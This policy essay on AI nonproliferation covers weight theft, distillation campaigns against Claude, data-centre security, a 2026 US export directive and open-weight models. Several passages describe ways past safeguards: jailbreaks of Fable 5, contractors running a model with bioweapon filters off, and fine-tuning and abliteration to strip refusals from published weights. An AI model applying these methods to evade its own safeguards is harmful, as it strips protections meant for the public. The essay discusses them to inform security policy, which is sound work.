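In October the security start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in outside software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details.

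Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and breaking the rules of the company's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

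The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights. It is more worrying as a first step towards stealing them, because salaries and private messages could help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to bribe or impersonate.

On 9 October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of anyone accessing model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. A hidden recorder could pick up research plans, though it couldn't copy weights.

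### Why a method can matter as much as a model

A stolen model is useful immediately but soon becomes outdated, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before publication could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

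Someone who steals methods for training large models still needs chips, data and engineers to use them, so these methods are worth most to governments and big companies. Terrorists and criminals would gain more from cheap ways of improving a public model, such as better fine-tuning or prompting techniques, which they could use without paying to train a model themselves.

Methods are also harder to guard because some fit into a few sentences, and they exist in code, documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing them, from hacking to seduction. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. Even the least capable attackers could use several of the 44 techniques, such as exploiting exposed passwords or approaching former employees.

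The main remedy is to divide research into compartments so that nobody knows more than their job requires. Protecting against leading state hackers would also involve strict travel rules, reports on personal relationships and rooms shielded against eavesdropping. At the highest level, researchers would need security clearances and could not work from home, and some might have to live on site. The experts agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical security essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted this.

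### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy would slow science because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and dividing research into compartments is designed to prevent this. It would also stop outsiders from checking a company's results or using its methods to build defences. Modern language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. If they had kept it secret, that would probably have slowed other companies' progress, but also work on medicine and translation.

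American nuclear law shows how far a government can take secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes weapon designs secret from conception and binds even people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had written it without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

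The 1946 law also ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress loosened the rules in 1958. A similar law for AI could similarly damage cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

The scarcity of uranium and plutonium also helped nuclear secrecy, but AI research often needs much less equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developing about half of the innovations behind two well-known models required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. It describes clusters that small as effectively undetectable, so independent researchers could rediscover many secret methods unnoticed. But some of the most important advances show their full benefit only in large training runs, which are easier to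 detect.

The case for legal secrecy is therefore strongest for methods that make a public model much better at tasks such as designing pathogens. Companies already have commercial reasons to protect their general training methods. A rule limited to these dangerous methods would also be easier for allies to copy, though officials would have to describe them without revealing how they work.

### How distillation works

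To distil a model, a developer asks it (the teacher) many questions and trains a weaker model (the student) on the answers. Written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to work through a problem. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American developers object when a competitor secretly distils a model it has no permission to copy.

Anthropic blocks customers in China, so Chinese companies reach Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations". The resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys. Some save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them as training data.

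In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude (Defense One, 2026). The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

By September Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It called Alibaba's the largest it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another group. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing its users' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for training.

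Distillation matters for nonproliferation because a model trained on another model's outputs can learn dangerous skills without learning the original's refusals. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if its training examples contained little about those subjects. If that holds generally, filtering out answers about pathogens would not be enough to prevent a distilled model from helping with dangerous biological tasks. Other researchers should test the claim, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

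### NSTM-4 and the Chinese response

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". It alleged that foreign entities mainly based in China were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns using proxy accounts and methods of breaking safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum named no companies. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the memorandum acknowledged that distilled copies fall short of the originals, but warned that their makers can remove the security features.

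The Next Web reports that the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a tougher bill the day before. It would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

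Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the memorandum's charges as allegations and groups it with the MATCH Act as evidence of American pressure for tighter controls on China. It also notes that during the May summit between Xi and Trump, Anthropic published a paper calling for measures to slow China's AI development. This context helps explain why a Chinese official might see the complaint as an attempt to protect American companies from competition, though it does not rebut the evidence about fake accounts.

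### What detection can and cannot show

A host can see how many requests an account sends, how it pays, and whether thousands of supposedly separate customers use the same unusual instruction. Such patterns can be good evidence of a coordinated campaign, but volume alone is weaker evidence. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a company using AI agents for programming could easily match.

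Even an accurate detector would flag many legitimate customers. Suppose that 5,000 of a host's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 legitimate customers. The host would have to investigate before closing accounts, while the distillers continued to collect answers.

It is also impossible to tell from logs how much a student model learned from the copied answers. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them, or inspecting the developer's training records. A similar writing style is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's answers, because AI-generated text is all over the internet. The host never sees what happens to conversations that a reseller has saved and sold.

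Limiting access to a model works better against distillation than detection alone, though it excludes more customers. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

### Data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere

When a developer stores model weights in a foreign data centre, the security of those weights depends partly on the host country's guards, police and courts. This is a pressing issue in the Gulf, where American companies are building data centres on a large scale. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The US government no longer has an export control specifically for model weights, but it could still attach security conditions to export licences for chips.

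Those conditions should state which attackers a site has to withstand, who may enter the server rooms, how fast data may leave, and how soon the operator must report a suspected theft. The weights should stay encrypted in storage, with the keys kept outside the country. The host government would need to promise not to force local staff to hand over data, because its own officials could try to steal the weights.

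RAND's list of threats includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which are harder to dismiss in the Gulf, within range of Iranian missiles, than in a peaceful country. Government Executive (2026) notes that data centres have recently become more attractive targets in times of geopolitical tension. Someone could take storage drives containing model weights in the confusion after a missile strike, although the strike itself would not spread the weights.

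Host countries also need a common minimum standard. Otherwise, the country whose rules cost the least to follow could attract the business and become the easiest place to steal from. RAND's security levels are too general to serve as that standard, since two inspectors could disagree about whether a site would stop a crime syndicate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into specific requirements for AI data centres.

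The strictest requirements need not apply to every model. A developer could keep its newest weights in its home country and serve Gulf customers over the internet, then install the model locally once equally capable weights are public. A model with unusual biological capabilities would have to stay in the home country longer. Gulf governments would probably object to receiving older models after paying for the buildings and electricity.

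### Vetting staff and sharing warnings

A. Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working for a subcontractor, and AI companies are also vulnerable through their contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key in 2026. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Nobody took the weights. Anthropic learned of the breach only when an outsider told it, and contained it within 90 minutes.

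Vetting should cover contractors who have access to a model, as well as researchers and data-centre staff. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to offer willing companies help with vetting, threat intelligence and data-centre security within 120 days. Allies could recognise one another's checks, so that an engineer cleared in London would not need to be vetted again in Washington.

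Excluding everyone born in a rival country would be a poor substitute for vetting individuals. American AI companies would lose many of their researchers, who could take their knowledge to competitors, and the exclusion would miss any spy born in America. Checks on conduct, debts and undisclosed foreign contacts are fairer and more informative, and giving staff access only to the secrets their work requires limits the damage when those checks fail.

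Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange security information through the Frontier Model Forum. All six members are American, so warnings need another route to European and Asian companies. NSPM-11 calls for a strategy to share findings about threatening foreign AI technologies with allies, and that strategy could provide one.

Warnings about resellers would be a good place to start. Anthropic found DeepSeek and Xiaomi requests coming through some of the accounts that Alibaba used. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research may have been legitimate, but the reseller made it hard to know who was doing it. Closing such services would hinder both distillers and anyone seeking help with a weapon.

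Governments also need to hear quickly about stolen weights. Anthropic (2026) proposes a policy framework that counts such a theft as a critical safety incident. A useful warning would describe what the stolen model can do, so that hospitals, banks and software makers in every country could fix their systems faster. Companies may hesitate to report a theft that embarrasses them or reveals a weakness, but a confidential channel with a short legal deadline would make them more likely to do so.

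### Should a country help its rival guard its models?

The United States and China each have reason to want the other's unpublished weights well guarded. A terrorist group does not care whose model it steals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a group has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing a dangerous model from American companies and a 30 per cent chance of stealing an equivalent one from Chinese companies. Its chance of getting at least one is

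1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5 per cent

Perfect American security would lower that only to 30 per cent, while raising Chinese security to the American level would lower it to just under 10 per cent. The benefit disappears once a developer publishes its weights, so the argument applies only to models that Chinese companies keep private or have not yet released.

The usual objection is that security advice reveals the adviser's methods. A Chinese intelligence officer who learned how an American company spots unusual data transfers would know how to avoid detection. Better Chinese security would also make it harder for American agencies to see what Chinese developers are building, or to sabotage a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues make the threat of sabotage central to their strategy, so they would have to weigh these losses against the lower risk of theft by terrorists.

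The rival may not want the help either. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but withheld its most advanced electronic locks. Pakistan suspected that American technology contained hidden switches and restricted access to its sites. Fudan University describes a similar Chinese fear that mandatory testing in the United States could let someone tamper with AI chips or install back doors. Beijing is unlikely to accept American security software for its most valuable models.

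As a compromise, the United States could encourage Chinese companies to reach SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels. Much of what a company needs to stop criminals and terrorists is established security practice, such as controlling access, dividing up networks and watching for insiders, so the United States could do this without revealing its defences against top intelligence agencies. Those agencies could probably still get into an SL3 company, so neither country would have to give up much spying.

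SL3 would not reliably stop a government such as North Korea's, whose hackers might be capable of SL4 operations. To help counter that threat, the two countries could warn each other when they see a third party trying to steal weights, much as the Soviet Union told Washington about South Africa's nuclear test site. They could name the target and the suspected thief without explaining how they found out. Even a vague warning can reveal something about a source, so each side would sometimes stay silent.

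## Controlling access to hosted models without cutting off allies

Good security keeps a model's weights on its developer's servers, but someone still has to decide who may send the model requests. Controls are easiest to apply here because the company can switch off the whole model within hours. In June 2026 the American government used this power against every foreign user, including those in allied countries, and American customers lost access too.

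### Four ways to release a powerful model

Developers and governments can combine the following methods, and usually do.

| Method | What it blocks | Whom it harms | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Most open requests for dangerous help | Programmers and security staff whose harmless requests get refused | Disguised purposes, split tasks and new ways around the safeguards |
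| Identity checks | Known offenders, and people who won't give a name | People without accepted documents or with good reason to stay anonymous | Stolen accounts, front companies and resellers |
| Vetted defenders first | Nearly everyone else, for some months | Defenders outside the first group, especially small or foreign ones | Misuse by someone inside a vetted organisation |
| Licensing by nationality | Foreigners, whether hostile or not | Allied users and the foreign staff of domestic companies | Domestic criminals, and foreigners using a citizen's account |

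Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of general release with safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then gets help only with those probably harmless requests. The drawback is that programmers get refusals while fixing ordinary bugs.

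Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, since otherwise they need little more than a new email address. A host can ask an individual for a passport, and a company for its registration and the names of its owners. But this identifies the account holder, who may not be the user. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose customers can build them into their own products, so there may be several companies between Anthropic and the person typing a request.

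Checking nationality is harder still. American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a host would need to see immigration papers as well as passports. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks. Checking every user would also create large stores of identity documents that criminals could steal.

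A more proportionate scheme requires more proof as the risk rises. Anyone could use the guarded model after an ordinary sign-up, while a security tester who wanted fewer refusals would have to prove their identity and employer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company opened an expanded verification programme along these lines on 6 October, with three levels of access for security professionals.

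### Who got Mythos, and who complained

Claude Mythos Preview is the main example of early access for vetted defenders. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. The flaws the model found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use that flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

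The launch partners all had their headquarters in the United States. Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about Mythos, and Shopifreaks (2026) reports that only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic by mid-April. The German agency had not yet been able to test the model. In Britain, by contrast, the AI minister confirmed that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos and acted on the findings, according to The Decoder.

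Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports that on 16 April an Anthropic executive said British banks would get the model within a week. But a later article, TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, still described AISI as the only body outside the United States with access, so the banks may have had to wait.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried about security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

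The European Union complained the most. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to seek access for European companies. According to a second-hand account from TeckNexus, Anthropic told the Commission to ask Washington for permission first. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was in talks to give the Commission access to its own model for finding software flaws.

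On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of the countries from the Financial Times:

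- in Europe, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- elsewhere, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea

NATO and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK were also due to get access, according to Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

These organisations started 56 days after the first group. The earlier formula for valuing lead time gives a rough estimate of the effect of this delay. With a lead of 6.5 months and τ at 6 months, a defender who starts 56 days late protects about 54 per cent of systems before attackers catch up, instead of 66 per cent. The real loss was probably smaller, because the first partners maintain software used worldwide. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a Belgian hospital benefits without using Mythos itself. But Microsoft will not repair software that the hospital or its national suppliers wrote.

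It makes sense to start with a small group, which is easier to vet and monitor, but that is a poor reason to choose every member from one country. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, so vetting has to become much faster in any case.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The same day, a member of AISI announced that its testers had developed a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in only a few hours. It extracted malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the testers had also made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range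 of harmful abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found another jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models three days after their release. Its older models remained available.

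On 26 June a second letter exempted Mythos 5 alone, for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The organisations that got the model back were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

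*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's reasons, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

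Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested the one exploit in Amazon's report on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code.

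If those tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and it did not justify an emergency shutdown. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and AISI's progress suggests that more serious jailbreaks were within reach, so the government may have had a better reason for concern than the one it gave. Some observers suspected that the shutdown was motivated by the government's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February and was still facing in court.

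The dispute ended with Anthropic training a new classifier and promising officials earlier access for testing and quick warnings about jailbreaks. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but allies cannot tell from that description what requirements a model must meet to stay available.

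### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department has often sent chip exporters these "is-informed" letters about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

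It is odd to cut off a Canadian accountant under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The larger objection is that the accountant may not have received an export at all. Under American rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS had also long treated remote computing as outside its rules, and the House bill on remote access suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

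The government could reply that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to a transfer, because the company might distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument would succeed. The regulations on releases inside the United States leave out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a controlled release just because someone might use such answers to distil the model.

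Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That would support controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the directive a week later, which restored the company's access but did not settle whether officials could issue another like it. As a clearer alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control stating the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without a federal AI law, the government will have to keep improvising with export controls and supply-chain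 rules.

### Informal control after June

The government continued to influence access after it lifted the directive. An executive order of 2 June had already told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give them access to new models for up to 30 days, according to Compliance Week. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision that developers had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

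Companies that wanted to become "trusted partners" had trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a programme that nobody outside the administration understood. By mid-October the government had a broader framework for new models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not determine whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

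In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, arguing that American authorities should test American models first. Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed its decision by 12 October, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays British and American press reports. The request made little sense as a security measure. AISI had found weaknesses in Fable's safeguards within hours in June, and with fewer skilled testers, criminals are more likely to find the next weakness first.

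### What allies concluded

The June shutdown alarmed politicians across Europe. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan 2026) reports that British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Canadian and Dutch figures also called access to frontier models critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

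G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. The scheme would let members build stronger defences against rivals such as China, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Arab News, 2026). The September request about AISI suggests that even Britain did not yet have a dependable promise of access.

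Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI. The EU had proposed a package of laws on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so the shutdown strengthened an existing plan. The package aims to triple European data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to attract €422 billion of investment in AI, chips, cloud services and software over a decade. The Commission has yet to confirm who will pay. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

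Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any state other than the United States and China can build frontier models at the leaders' pace. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws about 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer. National programmes also tend to depend on the United States, even though they are trying to reduce that dependence. About 70 per cent of the projects in one index of national AI programmes have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

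Satellite navigation is a worrying precedent for Washington. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and that possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo. Russia revived its own system and China built one, and together the three spent tens of billions of dollars. Allies would have the same doubts about an American promise of access to AI, and private ownership of the models would be a further problem.

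### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered hedge

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allies should prepare to lose access to American models, because a government can order a withdrawal within days and the customer usually has no contractual remedy. They propose that a country negotiate guarantees first. As fallbacks, it would run some models in its own data centres, share larger facilities with its neighbours, train people to operate them and keep fixing basic security weaknesses. The data centres would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than trying to train a frontier model.

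An organisation that depends on AI would have at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer state, and an open-weight model as a backup. It would store the weights locally, since download sites can close too, and practise switching between models. After a shutdown like June's, it would then still have AI tools, though worse ones.

The backup needs hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $2.6 million, before buildings, power and staff. A national cyber agency could afford that but most hospitals could not, so smaller organisations would have to share the hardware.

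Open-weight models also trail frontier models at hacking, so defenders would find them an imperfect substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski think a trailing model is good enough for much routine work, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and prioritizing repairs. It would do less well against an attacker with a better model. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing future models, and Washington could pressure allies not to use existing Chinese models.

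Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The request to withhold models from AISI, only three months after the events of June, supports them. The case for treating June as an aberration is that Fable 5 came back within three weeks and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

### When a control drives allies to open weights

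The directive was meant to keep hacking skills from hostile foreigners, but it also gave friendly ones a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. The Washington think tank CEPA argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and can find them in China's cheap open-weight models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expects countries that fear losing American AI to turn to Chinese alternatives. Both are commentators' predictions, and figures on how many customers actually switched would be much better evidence.

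A Dutch bank that installs a Chinese open-weight model harms nonproliferation only indirectly, because a terrorist could download the same file anyway. Once the bank runs its own copy, no outside host can notice an employee misusing it. More customers also give developers a stronger commercial reason to keep publishing weights. Most importantly, a government whose hospitals and banks depend on published weights is likely to oppose any agreement to limit publication, even for a model that could help design a pathogen.

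The control may gain little time to offset these drawbacks. Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumes that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind Fable. Even a few months could have helped defenders, but in June the ban also cut off their access to the model.

Governments should still have the power to suspend a model. If testers found a universal jailbreak that let anyone attack hospitals, a delay of a few hours could cause serious harm. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. The suspension damaged alliances because it came without warning or published criteria and applied to everyone at once.

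### What allies could agree on

**Agreed tests.** The participants first need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

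By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question because eight other models could write the same exploit. A universal jailbreak would score high on the second. The draft does not yet give a score at which a government should act, and companies that lose money from a suspension should not set that threshold alone. The American and British testing institutes could set it, since they have already worked together on Kimi K3. Each would need to repeat the other's important tests within a few days.

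Woodward and Rogoyski call for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies when access fails. The length of notice before a suspension could depend on the test result. If criminals are already using a jailbreak against a power grid, the government should suspend access at once and explain itself to allies within a day. After a finding like Amazon's, the government could allow about three weeks for repairs, since Anthropic needed 18 days to train a new classifier and settle the matter with officials.

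A government could also order a narrower suspension. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a company could temporarily send all hacking-related requests to a weaker model while translation and medical research continued. This would not stop a jailbreak that hides a request's purpose from the classifiers, which would require a full suspension.

To guarantee access for defenders, each ally would nominate its cyber agency, emergency responders and operators of essential services. The host would check them in advance, along with their foreign staff, and keep their accounts open during a general suspension. In June, a company had to cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, but it could have kept a list of approved accounts open. The host should still be able to close an account that an attacker has taken over.

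In return, allies would secure their accounts, forbid staff to share them and report the flaws they find to software makers everywhere. They would also contribute testers, which would give Washington a practical reason to keep its promise. An ally that wanted more certainty could ask for a copy of the model in a data centre on its own territory. Washington would find that copy harder to switch off, but it would be one more copy to protect from theft.

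Kyle Chan's proposal for shared warnings about dangerous users could start as a list of banned users that allied hosts maintain jointly. A useful entry would include the reason for the ban, the strength of the evidence, payment details and any connected companies. Because the list would be based on conduct, hosts could use it to block an American criminal whom a nationality rule would not cover, without blocking law-abiding Canadians.

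Sharing ban lists makes mistakes more harmful, because a person wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major model. An entry should therefore lead the next company to check the person more closely instead of refusing them automatically, and it should expire unless the company that added it renews it. People also need a way to appeal. European privacy law would require clear limits on what companies may share, so the lists should start with attempted weapons work and major intrusions. Warning Chinese companies too would be worthwhile in the most serious cases, since a banned person could turn to them next.

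## Handling models whose weights are published

A list of banned users helps only if a host checks it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines has no account to close, and neither the developer nor a government sees the requests. Publication is therefore the hardest route to block. A developer can do little after losing control of the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to copy. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies stayed in circulation.

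Safeguards built into the model can also be removed, because anyone who has the weights can change them. One method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, here on examples of answers it would normally refuse to give. Another method, abliteration, takes less computing power. It compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the pattern that goes with refusal, and removes that pattern from the weights. Only one person has to do this, since they can post the altered copy for everyone else.

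Hardware is the main remaining limit. Buying the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost millions of dollars. Renting them would cost a group under $200 an hour, assuming $3 per chip per hour, but the cloud company could identify the group. Smaller models run on a single gaming chip, but they are weaker.

Users also need the skill to install the model, connect it to hacking tools and keep many agents working on the same job, and a biological attack requires a laboratory as well. People without the hardware or the skill usually go to a company that hosts the open-weight model, which can check identities and refuse requests like any other host. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published K3 under its own licence, which places duties on large hosting businesses but none on organisations that use the model internally.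 Governments could require these hosts to check identities without restricting publication. That would stop casual misuse, but not misuse by a gang with its own small cluster.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 while Moonshot still held the only copies. They published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due to be released. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, only after its release in November 2025.

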